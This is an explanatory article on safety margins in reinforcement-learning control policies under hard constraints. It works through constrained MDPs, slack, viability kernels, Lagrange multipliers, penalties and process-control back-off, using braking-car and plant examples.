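# Safety margins in control policies trained by reinforcement learning under hard constraints

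## What do hard limit and safety margin mean for a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A training program tries actions, in a simulator or on a real machine, receives a score after each one, and adjusts the controller to increase the total score. Engineers have applied the method to walking robots, drones, data centre cooling and electric car charging. Most of these machines have safety limits, such as a top speed, a maximum temperature or a wall. A controller often scores better by running close to a limit than by staying well inside it.

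The policy is the learned rule that picks the actions. It takes in a state, meaning what the controller knows about the situation (position, speed, distance to the car in front), and returns an action, such as how hard to brake. Many policies return a set of probabilities and draw the action at random from them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines the term in this general sense. The reward is the score after each action, and training tries to maximise the expected total reward, which is the total for a run averaged over many runs. Later rewards usually count for a little less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number at or just below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value.

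A limit needs a signal of its own. The designer therefore adds a cost, a second number that the machine incurs when it does something unwanted, and caps the total. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the usual form, which in slightly simpler notation is:

maximise R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

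Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, E[ ] is the average over runs, and d is the cost limit.

Suppose a car is driving on a road with a speed limit of 20 m/s. Its policy acts ten times a second, a drive lasts 1,000 steps, and the reward is the distance covered. The cost is 1 for each step above 20 m/s and 0 for every other step. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated test tasks, uses this kind of cost for robots that earn reward by moving fast. The speed limits in those tasks are tight. According to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), each is half the top speed that a robot reached after a million steps of training with PPO, a standard algorithm with no limit built in. The car's cost limit d is 25, so it may speed for 25 steps per drive on average. The cost is undiscounted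 because with γ = 0.99, speeding at step 500 would count for less than 1% of speeding at the start, and a policy could break the speed limit late in the drive while adding almost nothing to the total cost.

### Four kinds of limit

The CMDP formula caps an average but doesn't control how the speeding is spread within a drive or across drives. That is acceptable for some purposes, and in *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) give wear and tear and resource use as examples, calling such limits soft.

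A chance constraint caps the probability that anything goes wrong during a whole run. For the car it reads:

P( vₜ ≤ 20 at every step t ) ≥ 1 − δ

where vₜ is the speed and δ is the share of drives that may contain a violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this form for collision avoidance. They point out that a suitable choice of cost can make an expected-cost limit imply a chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent.

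A designer can also impose a limit at each step separately:

E[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξₜ for every t

If the cost is 1 when the vehicle is speeding and 0 otherwise, the left side of the constraint is the probability of speeding at step t. The threshold ξₜ limits this probability at each step and can change along the road. A policy therefore can't make up for frequent speeding on one stretch by speeding less elsewhere.

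The strictest version leaves no allowance at all:

P( vₜ > 20 at any step t ) = 0

This is what a hard constraint means. The table applies all four to two policies. Policy A speeds for exactly 20 steps in every drive, at random moments. Policy B obeys the limit in 98% of drives and speeds from start to finish in the other 2%.

| Limit | Requirement for the car | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
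| Expected total cost | At most 25 speeding steps per drive on average | Met (20) | Met (20) |
| Chance constraint | Speeding in at most 2.5% of drives | Broken (100%) | Met (2%) |
| Limit at every step | At most a 0.0025% chance of speeding at each step | Broken (2%) | Broken (2%) |
| Zero probability | No speeding in any drive | Broken | Broken |

Policy A would pass as safe in the CMDP sense, with room to spare, and it breaks the law on every trip.

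With the numbers in the table, each requirement implies the ones above it. If at most 2.5% of drives contain any speeding, and a drive has 1,000 steps, the average number of speeding steps per drive cannot exceed 25. If the chance of speeding is at most 0.0025% at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of any speeding during the drive is at most the sum of those chances, 2.5%. Wachi and colleagues use the same inequality to show when a limit on expected cost is a conservative substitute for a chance constraint. This ranking depends on the thresholds. If the per-step limit were 2.5%, Policy A would satisfy it but still violate the chance constraint, which uses the same percentage.

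The same problem arises when a designer averages safety over time. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a chance constraint with the average, over all steps, of the probability of being safe, because ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise that quantity. A high average is necessary for the chance constraint but not sufficient. For example, Policy A is within the speed limit 98% of the time but has zero probability of completing a drive without a violation.

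*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a cumulative limit, or budget, with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. If the limit applied only to average consumption, the car could still run out of charge on many trips. A driver would want total consumption to stay within the battery's charge on every trip, or P( Σ c ≤ d ) = 1. Wachi and colleagues prove that this constraint is equivalent to capping each step at whatever budget remains. If the speeding allowance worked this way, a car that had used up its 25 steps would have to obey the speed limit for the rest of the drive.

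Kanwar and colleagues argue that a positive cost limit is the wrong specification wherever a violation means catastrophe, since no collision with a person is acceptable. A limit such as 25, the usual value in *Safety-Gymnasium*, is then more a setting to tune than a statement of the task. The argument is sound for collisions but weaker for briefly speeding on an empty road. In practice, as they acknowledge, nobody can in general compute the probability of a violation over an unlimited future, so they go back to the CMDP and set the cost limit d to 0. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that the probability of a violation is also zero.

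### Slack and safety margin

Policy A has an expected cost of 20 against a limit of 25. The unused 5 is its slack, d − C(π). Fan and colleagues track the same quantity with the sign reversed and stress that it is a difference in cost. (They also prove that the best policy has no slack at all whenever the highest-reward policy would break the limit.)

The safety margin measures how far the physical state is from the limit. *V-OCBF* (2025) computes the margin for a speed limit by subtracting the current speed from the threshold. If the limit is 20 m/s, a car has a margin of 5 m/s when driving at 15 m/s and 0.1 m/s when driving at 19.9 m/s. The 0-or-1 cost is 0 at both of those speeds, and it is 1 whether the car is driving at 20.1 m/s or 30 m/s.

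So a policy can have slack without much safety margin, or the reverse. A car that holds 19.9 m/s for the whole drive has a cost of zero and the full 25 units of slack, but a gust of wind or a slight descent would push it over the limit. Another car might cruise at 12 m/s for 975 steps and then sprint at 30 m/s for 25. It has no slack left, but its safety margin is 8 m/s for 97.5% of the drive.

When the cost limit is zero, every policy that satisfies it has a cost of exactly zero and therefore zero slack, whether it drives at 10 m/s or at 19.9 m/s. Slack therefore cannot distinguish a cautious policy from a bold one, so the safety margin is needed to tell them apart. A report of "zero violations" in a table of results is compatible with either kind of policy.

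### The boundary before the limit

A margin measured in the present can also mislead. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s² at most, with no room to steer around. The distance it needs to stop is

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

At 15 m from the obstacle, the car can no longer avoid a crash, although measured by distance its safety margin is still 15 m. Even under full braking, it hits the obstacle less than a second later at about 12.6 m/s. The last point at which any action could have prevented the crash was 10 m farther back.

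*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the braking car to introduce what roboticists call inevitable collision states, in which no available braking or steering can prevent an impact. The complement of such states has a name too. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the machine can still respect the limit for ever. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, define it through a set F of failure states:

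K = { s : there is a policy for which P( sₜ ∉ F ) = 1 at every later step t }

For the car, K contains every state in which x ≥ v²/(2a), where x is the distance to the obstacle. The edge of K is 6.25 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s and about 56 m at 30 m/s. If the brakes took half a second to engage, the edge at 20 m/s would move out to 35 m. A controller that monitors only distance cannot locate the edge, because it moves with speed.

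A margin that takes the future into account repairs the measure. Control engineers compute one by a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the formula:

V(s) = sup over π of inf over t of h(sₜ)

where h is the present margin, such as the distance to the obstacle. Read from the inside out, the formula finds the smallest margin that occurs along a trajectory and then picks the policy that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) accordingly describes V as the minimal safety margin that the system can achieve under optimal behaviour. For the car, V is x − v²/(2a). At 15 m it equals −10 m: the car is ten metres of road short. Wherever V is negative, failure is certain under any policy, and in the wording of *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space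 Reachability Analysis* (2025) the robot is "doomed".

In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulate a car that can brake at 10 m/s². In one test, the controller replanned every 0.1 seconds but checked for a collision only five steps ahead. By the time the obstacle came within that window, the car was going too fast to stop, and it crashed despite braking as hard as it could. With a ten-step window, the controller could avoid a crash from almost every state where any controller could.

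The distance between the edge and the visible limit depends on the machine. For the speed limit, the two nearly coincide on a level road, since a car at 20 m/s can always slow down. On a steep descent with weak brakes, the edge would be at a lower speed than the limit, because a car still under the limit might be unable to avoid exceeding it.

The viability kernel contains every state from which some policy could keep satisfying the limit, but the learned policy may not manage it from all of them. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the limit now from the states in which a given policy will go on satisfying it. If the car's policy has only learned to brake at 4 m/s², the edge of its safe region lies 50 m from the obstacle, however good the brakes are. Yang and colleagues found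 that this region grew during training. After 10 rounds, their learned policy still crashed from fast starting states that a better policy could have survived, but after 10,000 rounds its region nearly filled the kernel. Hao and colleagues trained a network to predict the edge in a similar braking task. Its estimate followed the true stopping boundary over most of the range but was less accurate in states rarely visited during training.

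### Conservative and aggressive policies

"Conservative" and "aggressive" compare policies on the same task. A policy is more conservative than another if it keeps more slack or a larger safety margin, and more aggressive if it keeps less. A policy can be conservative by one measure and aggressive by the other, so it helps to say which is meant. For example, the car that holds 19.9 m/s is conservative in its use of the cost limit but aggressive in its speed.

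Yang and colleagues controlled how conservative the policy was with a single number, k. They required the car's distance to the obstacle to be at least k times the square of its speed. At k = 0.05, which gives exactly the car's stopping distance, the car held its speed for a while and then braked. At k = 0.5, it slowed down at once. The type of rule also affected when the car braked. A rule that only forbade the car to leave the allowed region let it keep its speed up to the edge, and adding a limit on how quickly it could approach the edge made it brake sooner.

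Neither tendency is an error in itself. Suppose two cars approach an obstacle at 20 m/s. One starts braking 26 m away and the other 60 m away, and each brakes evenly to stop just short. On a dry road, both satisfy the hard constraint, and the late braker arrives about 1.7 seconds sooner. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 5 m/s², stopping takes 40 m, so the late braker hits the obstacle at nearly 12 m/s, while the early one still stops in time. Which policy is better depends on how often the road is wet and how well the designer knows what the brakes can do.

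Caution can also prevent a robot from completing its task. In a dense crowd, a robot that plans for the worst thing every pedestrian might do can have no admissible way to move forward. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

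## Does the best policy keep a margin, and what does a margin cost?

A policy that is best under a limit on expected cost usually has no margin. Fan and colleagues prove this for a CMDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted totals, where the designer may choose any stationary policy (one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state). If at least one policy meets the cost limit d, and every policy that earns the highest possible reward breaks it, then every policy that is best within the limit has an expected cost of exactly d.

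The best policy may run right along a physical limit or stay metres away from it, and an extra metre of safety margin may reduce the reward a lot or not at all.

### Why the best policy uses up its cost limit

Suppose a car has three driving policies, and the cost is again the number of speeding steps per drive. The cautious policy earns a reward of 4 at a cost of 0, the brisk one earns 9 at a cost of 20, and the fast one earns 10 at a cost of 40. If the cost limit is 25, the fast policy exceeds it and the brisk policy is 5 steps under it.

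The car can earn more reward than the brisk policy by mixing two policies. Before each drive, it randomly picks the fast policy with probability 1/4 or the brisk one with probability 3/4. The expected cost is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25, and the expected reward is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 10 = 9.25. This is 0.25 more reward than the brisk policy earns alone, and it leaves no slack under the cost limit.

The same move improves any policy that has slack, as long as some other policy earns more. To make this precise, Fan and colleagues use the occupancy measure, which describes how a policy divides its time:

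ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P( sₜ = s, aₜ = a )

This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. The shares add up to 1, and they are all one needs to compute the reward and the cost:

R(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)  and  C(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Both totals are weighted sums of the shares, so if a policy's shares lie a quarter of the way from the brisk policy's to the fast policy's, its reward and cost do too. Such a policy always exists because the set of possible occupancy measures is convex, meaning that the weighted average of any two members is also a member. The car therefore doesn't need the draw before each drive. A single policy that chooses action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, b), summing over all actions b, has the same expected reward and cost.

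The proof then takes five steps.

1. Suppose that a policy π* is best within the limit but has slack, so C(π*) < d. Let π₊ be a policy with the highest reward of all. By assumption, C(π₊) > d.
2. R(π₊) must be greater than R(π*). If they were equal, π* would be a reward-maximising policy that meets the limit, and the assumption rules that out.
3. Mix the two occupancy measures, with weight w on π₊ and 1 − w on π*. For any w above 0, the reward (1 − w)R(π*) + wR(π₊) is greater than R(π*).
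4. The cost of the mixture is (1 − w)C(π*) + wC(π₊). It stays at or below d as long as w is at most (d − C(π*)) / (C(π₊) − C(π*)), which is a positive number.
5. So some policy meets the limit and earns more than π*, which contradicts step 1.

The largest weight allowed for the brisk policy in step 4 is (25 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 1/4, which is the probability in the example.

A robot's position and speed are continuous, so it has infinitely many possible states. The mixing argument still holds when states and actions are bounded, because the occupancy measures still form a convex set. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) relies on this convexity.

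An expected cost of exactly 25 is an average over drives. If each policy's cost is the same in every drive, the car that picks between the two policies at random before setting off incurs 20 in three drives out of four and 40 in the other. The best policy under the CMDP limit therefore exceeds the limit in a quarter of its drives. With one limit, a mixture of two policies is enough. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a general version for long-run averages, in which an optimum needs at most r + 1 deterministic policies if r independent limits bind.

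### The price of slack

The best reward depends on the cost limit. In the example, the designer can read the whole relationship off the three policies.

| Cost limit d | Best mixture | Best reward | Reward lost by tightening the limit by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% cautious, 75% brisk | 7.75 | 0.25 |
| 20 | Brisk only | 9 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 75% brisk, 25% fast | 9.25 | 0.05 |
| 50 | Fast only | 10 | 0 |

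A designer who wants 5 units of slack under a limit of 25 can train the policy against a limit of 20. This lowers the reward by 0.25, or about 3%. Another 5 units of slack lower it by a further 1.25, because the car must now replace brisk driving with cautious driving. The total loss for 10 units is 1.5, or 16% of the reward.

In every CMDP, each further unit of margin below the limit loses at least as much reward as the one before. This is because the best reward is a concave function of the limit, which Paternain and colleagues prove, again by mixing policies. For example, a half-and-half mixture of the best policies for limits of 10 and 30 has an expected cost of at most 20, so the best reward at a limit of 20 is at least the average of the best rewards at 10 and 30. A curve with this property can flatten as the limit loosens but can't get steeper.

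The Lagrange multiplier λ is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the current cost limit is relaxed. Lee (2026), in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes multipliers as the value of relaxing a constraint. The designer can drop the limit, subtract λ for each unit of cost, and look for the policy with the highest R(π) − λC(π). At λ = 0.05, the cautious policy scores 4, while the brisk and fast policies both score 8, as does every mixture of those two, including the one with a cost of exactly 25. The brisk policy scores higher than the fast one at λ = 0.1, with 7 against 6, and the fast one scores higher at λ = 0.01, with 9.6 against 8.8. A cost of 25 is optimal only at λ = 0.05. Paternain and colleagues prove that the right λ always gives the same best value as the limit itself, provided that at least one policy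 has some slack.

A multiplier of 0.05 is accurate only for small changes. For ten units of slack, it predicts a loss of 0.5, which is a third of the true loss. Because the curve is concave, the multiplier can understate the loss from a large margin but never overstate it.

The price also has a ceiling. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in qπ-realizable Constrained MDPs* (2024) contains a short proof, which the paper builds on the slack of the safest available policy. At the right price, no policy scores more than the best reward R*, if the score is R(π) + λ(d − C(π)). The safest policy's score is its own reward plus λ times its slack. Rearranging gives:

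λ ≤ (R* − reward of the safest policy) / (slack of the safest policy)

At d = 25, the ceiling is (9.25 − 4) / 25 = 0.21, well above the true price. At d = 15, it is 3.75 / 15 = 0.25, which equals the true price. As the limit d approaches zero, so does the slack in the denominator, and the formula no longer gives a ceiling. At d = 0, no policy has any slack, so the condition that Paternain and colleagues need also fails.

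### Where the boundary theorem fails or has no content

Some limits don't bind. With a cost limit of 50, the fast policy is allowed and earns the highest reward, so its 10 units of slack don't reduce the reward. A limit also doesn't bind if several policies tie for the highest reward and one of them meets the limit. If the car had a second route that also earned 10 but had a cost of only 15, it could take that route under the limit of 25 and keep 10 units of slack without losing any reward.

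The optimum may also have slack because too few policies are available. If the car's software can't randomise, the designer must pick one of the three policies. The best choice at d = 25 is then the brisk one, which has a cost of only 20. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the only optimal policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, so no deterministic policy can match it. Fan and colleagues therefore extend their theorem only to policy classes that can reach the true constrained optimum.

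Large neural networks come close to satisfying this condition. Paternain and colleagues consider a network that can imitate any policy closely enough that, in each state, the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε. They prove that its occupancy measure is then off by at most ε/(1 − γ). A good enough network can make this error as small as one likes, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) is large for tasks with a long horizon. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in each state can grow to 0.1 in the occupancy measure, where the largest possible difference is 2. The result concerns what a network can represent, and training may stop at a worse policy.

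Under hard constraints, the argument fails at the mixing step. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares two limits on the actions a policy may draw. If the limit applies to their average, mixing a rewarding action that violates it with a safe one can beat any single allowed action. If every action the policy might draw must satisfy the limit, mixing gains nothing, and some deterministic policy is optimal. Similarly, if the car must stay within 25 speeding steps on every drive, it can never use the fast policy. The brisk policy is then the best of the three, and it leaves 5 of the 25 steps unused.

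Using more of the limit doesn't by itself make a policy good, either. The car could reach the expected cost limit of 25 by driving fast 62.5% of the time and cautiously the rest, but its reward would be 7.75, less than the 9 that the brisk policy earns while staying below the limit. Although the theorem implies that the best policy is on the boundary, most policies there are suboptimal.

When d = 0, the theorem is still true but uninformative, because every policy that meets the limit has zero slack, however good or bad it is. The theorem therefore doesn't imply anything about how far below the speed limit the best policy drives.

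### Turning unused slack into reward

Training changes a policy in small steps and can rarely use mixtures of finished policies, so a designer may want to know how much a network that has stopped short of the limit could gain from a small change. Fan and colleagues derive a formula for that gain.

The network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The reward gradient g_r lists how much the expected reward changes per unit change in each parameter, and the cost gradient g_c does the same for cost. Take a step along g_c that is just long enough to use a fraction β of the slack. Then

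reward gained ≈ β × slack × ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²

Here ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and ‖g_c‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries in g_c. For small changes, the ratio is the amount of reward exchanged per unit of cost.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g_r = (0.3, 0.1) and g_c = (0, 2). The exchange rate is (0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 2) / 4 = 0.05. If the policy has 5 units of slack and the step uses 80% of it, the predicted reward gain is 0.8 × 5 × 0.05 = 0.2. The step increases the second parameter by 2, which raises the cost by 4 and the reward by 0.2, as predicted.

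The gain is positive only if ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is positive, meaning that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which they may not do early in training. For example, a car that weaves and surges will speed more often and also arrive later. Smoother driving would raise its reward and lower its cost, so using up the slack would make the policy worse.

The slack must also be small because the formula treats both gradients as constant over the step. Fan and colleagues bound the resulting error by Lβ²(slack)² / (2‖g_c‖²), where L caps how quickly the gradients can change. Halving the slack halves the predicted gain but quarters this error bound.

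The two-parameter example has another source of reward. Changing the first parameter by 1 adds 0.3 to the reward, more than the policy can gain by using all of its slack, and to a first approximation leaves the cost unchanged. Most of the reward that a policy well inside the limit is missing may therefore be due to unfinished training, and very little to caution. Fan and colleagues warn that slack alone is not a general measure of lost reward. Their training algorithm, boundary-seeking policy gradient, uses both sources of reward. Once the policy is at the boundary and can gain no more reward, to a first approximation, without changing the cost, g_r is a multiple of g_c. If the policy is also locally the best within the limit, the exchange rate is the Lagrange multiplier.

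### Safety margins that cost almost nothing

A policy can be exactly at a limit even when moving away from it would barely worsen the result. In the simplest case, which Lee gives as an exercise, the task is to minimise x² subject to x ≥ 0. The answer is x = 0, which is on the limit, but the multiplier is zero because allowing x to go below zero would not improve the result. Tightening the limit to x ≥ 0.1 raises the minimum from 0 to only 0.01. If the task were to minimise x itself, the same margin would raise the minimum by 0.1, ten times as much.

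A robot crossing a room can face either situation. Suppose it has to travel 20 m and a partition juts out from one wall halfway along. If the partition's tip just touches the straight line between start and goal, the shortest path leaves no clearance. Keeping 1 m away from the tip lengthens the path by about 10 cm, or 0.5%, and keeping 2 m away lengthens it by about 40 cm. If the partition reaches 5 m past the line, the robot already has to detour around it, and 1 m of clearance adds about 1 m more. If the partition stops 3 m short of the line, a clearance of up to 3 m adds no length.

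How much a margin reduces performance depends on how strongly the limit constrains the path the robot would otherwise take. The loss is large when the best path follows the limit for a long time, as in fast battery charging at the maximum voltage, and small when the best path touches the limit only briefly or never reaches it.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, measured an extreme case in a small simulation of a hovering craft with one state variable, s, and one action between 0 and 0.8. A fixed controller proposed the action 0.7 − 0.3s at each step, and the craft carried out the nearest action inside a learned safe set. A program learned this set by trial and error over 20 short runs totalling 196 steps, during which the craft failed four times.

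The safe set was an estimate of the viable set, which contains every state-action pair that keeps the craft inside the viability kernel. The experiment defined cost as the squared distance from the action that the fixed controller proposed, so the lowest-cost policy corrects the controller as little as safety permits. Although the estimate was 43% too small, the learned policy's actions differed from those of the lowest-cost policy by only 2% of the action range on average, and by 10% at most.

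Massiani and colleagues explain the result using the critical set, which contains the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the controller's proposal as the best safe action is. To give the right correction everywhere, a learned safe set only has to exclude the critical set and include the best safe actions. It can mislabel any other action as safe or unsafe, because the craft would never take it. Most of the missing 43% was among these other actions.

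They then replaced the fixed controller with one that proposed actions at random. Every part of the viable set now mattered because a proposal could land anywhere, and any safe action missing from the estimate would be corrected needlessly if proposed. After 197 steps, the learned set was 9% too small, and the policy was too restrictive to the same degree. A safe set that is good enough for one controller may therefore be too restrictive for another. This matters in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps changing during training, and Massiani and colleagues note that the critical set would change with it. Their 2% also measures a difference in actions on a toy problem rather than lost reward, and a small change in action could lose a lot of reward on a machine where reward depends strongly on the limit.

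Whether a limit has a price can change from day to day. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, uses a cow barn as an example. A fan normally runs at 50% of its top speed. The carbon dioxide concentration must stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 °C and 20 °C. On most days the barn is comfortably within all three limits, and a slightly stricter one would change nothing. When the barn is crowded, carbon dioxide rises to its limit and the fan has to speed up. In cold weather, the extra ventilation also pulls the temperature towards 5 °C, so more margin on one limit means less on the other. Skogestad gives air quality priority and lets the temperature fall below 5 °C if both limits cannot hold. (In an extended version of the example, an expensive heater makes up the difference, which puts a price on clean air in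 winter.)

### Back-off in process control

Chemical engineers have put prices on margins for decades, because a plant often makes the most money at the highest temperature, pressure or flow that it can tolerate. They call a limit active if the plant should run right at it under current conditions. The margin they leave is the back-off, the difference between the limit and the value at which the controller aims. Skogestad's textbook chapter *Economic Plant-wide Control* gives the loss as:

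loss = λ × back-off

The multiplier λ now gives the value of each unit of a physical quantity, such as profit per degree, so the formula applies directly to a safety margin.

The chapter's example is a driver who wants to arrive as early as possible on a road with a limit of 80 km/h. The speedometer may be off by 5 km/h, and the cruise control lets the speed wander by another 3 km/h. If the car must never exceed the limit, the driver has to set the cruise control to 72 km/h. If the limit applies only to the average speed, the driver can set it to 75 km/h, because the wandering averages out when the controller keeps correcting its errors. A hard constraint therefore needs more back-off than a limit on the average.

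A 100 km drive takes 75 minutes at 80 km/h and about 83 minutes at 72 km/h. At the 80 km/h limit, slowing down adds time at a rate of 0.94 minutes per km/h, so the formula predicts that the 8 km/h margin adds 7.5 minutes. It actually adds 8.3 minutes, because each further km/h of slowing adds more time than the last.

A better cruise control can recover some of this time. If it held the speed to within 1 km/h, the driver could set it to 74 km/h without added risk and arrive more than two minutes sooner. Skogestad calls reducing the variation and then moving the target towards the limit the "squeeze and shift" rule. Likewise, a learned policy that holds its speed steady can run closer to the limit than one that oscillates, and earn more reward with the same probability of a violation.

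The best policy can therefore stay well back from a physical limit without being too cautious. The braking car needs 25 m to stop on a dry road and 40 m on a wet one. If it can't tell which road it is on and must never hit the obstacle, it has to start braking at 40 m. That is 15 m earlier than a dry road requires, and braking steadily from there adds up to three quarters of a second. Yet no policy with the same information can safely start braking later. A sensor that detected water would let the car recover the lost time on dry roads, much as a more accurate speedometer would help the driver.

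According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the best back-off, or margin, depends on the plant's dynamics, the type and size of the disturbances, and the control system. The margin and the policy therefore have to be chosen together. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) does this with reinforcement learning, tightening each limit during training and searching for the smallest back-offs that keep the probability of meeting the limits at or above a required level. Larger back-offs would also achieve that probability but would reduce performance.

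Every unit of back-off at a plant's bottleneck reduces the output of the whole plant, while a margin elsewhere may not reduce it at all. Skogestad recommends setting the production rate at the bottleneck, so that a controller there can hold the limiting quantity as close to its limit as possible. In a gas plant, for instance, the bottleneck may be the pressure in the well, which must not fall below 170 bar, or a compressor already running at full speed.

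An optimistic model can make the required back-off look smaller than it is. In *Self-Optimizing Steady-State Back-Off Approach for Control Structure Selection*, Bottari, Marchetti and Marchetti (2019) review methods that assume perfect control to simplify the calculation. Under that assumption, the controlled quantities never deviate from their targets, so the back-off for such deviations is zero, and the real plant may then violate its limits. They point out that engineers have to recompute the back-offs afterwards in a simulation that includes the controller's errors. Similarly, a policy trained in a simulator without gusts, sensor errors or worn brakes has no reason to learn a margin, because a margin there lowers reward without preventing any violations.

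## How do penalties and Lagrange multipliers set the distance to the limit?

The simplest way to train a policy under a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every unit of cost. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then be used to maximise R(π) − pC(π), where p is a number the designer fixes beforehand. The designer controls the expected cost only indirectly, through p, and it often jumps as p changes.

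For the car with three driving policies and a cost limit of 25, a penalty p below 0.05 selects the fast policy, which breaks the limit. A penalty between 0.05 and 0.25 selects the brisk policy, and a higher one selects the cautious policy. The best mixture of policies scores highest only at p = 0.05, where it ties with the fast and brisk policies.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a tie in which no penalty singles out the best policy. A machine can stay in a safe state for no reward or take a rewarding action that leads to failure. Under the small risk that the designer allows, the best policy takes the rewarding action 10% of the time. If the penalty for failing is below 10, the policy that maximises the penalised reward always takes that action and fails. If the penalty is above 10, it never takes the action. At exactly 10, every probability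 of taking it, from 0 to 100%, scores the same.

Trained networks show a smoother version of this trade-off. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10. A later version of the study covers eight *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks, with ten runs per weight. Return (the total reward) and cost both fell as the weight rose, except over small ranges of weights in two tasks. The weight at which the average cost crossed a limit of 25 differed between tasks, and runs with the same weight varied widely. In one task, where a robot earns reward by circling, the weight read off the curve for that limit gave an average cost of only 4.75.

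### Penalties that recover the constrained optimum

A fixed penalty works much better when the limit is zero. Massiani and colleagues study a machine with no random disturbances that starts inside the viability kernel and incurs a penalty p if it fails. They prove that when p is above some finite threshold p*, every policy that maximises the penalised reward avoids failure and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. The proof assumes that a machine outside the kernel fails within some fixed number of steps, and that training maximises only the penalised reward, without the bonus for random actions that many algorithms add.

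The idea is to make leaving the kernel a bad bargain from every state. A machine that leaves can collect some reward before it fails, but it then incurs the penalty, which discounting has shrunk by a factor of at most γᵀ. A sufficient threshold is:

p* = [ r_out (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

r_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, r_leave is the highest reward for a step that ends outside it, and r_stay is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. V_min is the lowest total reward that the best safe policy earns from any state in the kernel.

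Suppose the car that approaches an obstacle at up to 20 m/s earns a reward equal to the distance it covers, at most 2 m per step. Braking from top speed takes 2.5 seconds, so a car that has left the kernel crashes within 25 steps. A stopped car earns nothing, so V_min and r_stay are zero. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a threshold of about 62, so a penalty equal to the reward for about 62 m of driving is enough to prevent the crash. With γ = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 290, because discounting over 25 steps removes most of the penalty's weight.

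Above the threshold, a larger penalty doesn't add any safety margin. The penalty keeps the best policy from crossing the edge of the kernel, but the reward determines how close the policy comes to that edge. Whether p is 100 or 10,000, the best policy can brake at the last possible moment, 25 m from the obstacle, if that earns the most reward.

The reward also affects how large the penalty must be. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When it earned reward only at its target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned 1 for being near the right height at any speed, even one that made failure unavoidable, the penalty had to reach 111. Their formula suggests penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure rather than the crash, which shortens T, the time between failure becoming unavoidable and the penalty.

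Disturbances weaken the result because if a gust of wind can cause a failure from any state, the viability kernel is empty and no safe policy exists. A larger penalty then makes the policy more cautious but reduces its reward. For neural networks, Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite threshold exists, since a network's estimates inside and outside the kernel affect each other. They also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration.

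For a positive limit, the designer can make a fixed penalty work by applying it only to the excess over the limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts κ × max(0, C − d), so a policy within the limit keeps its full reward. The paper proves that the penalised problem has the same best policies as the constrained one once κ exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier. The table shows where different penalties place the best policy for the car.

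| Change to the reward | Expected cost of the best policy at d = 25 |
|---|---|
| Subtract 0.1 × cost | 20 |
| Subtract 0.1 × excess | 25 |
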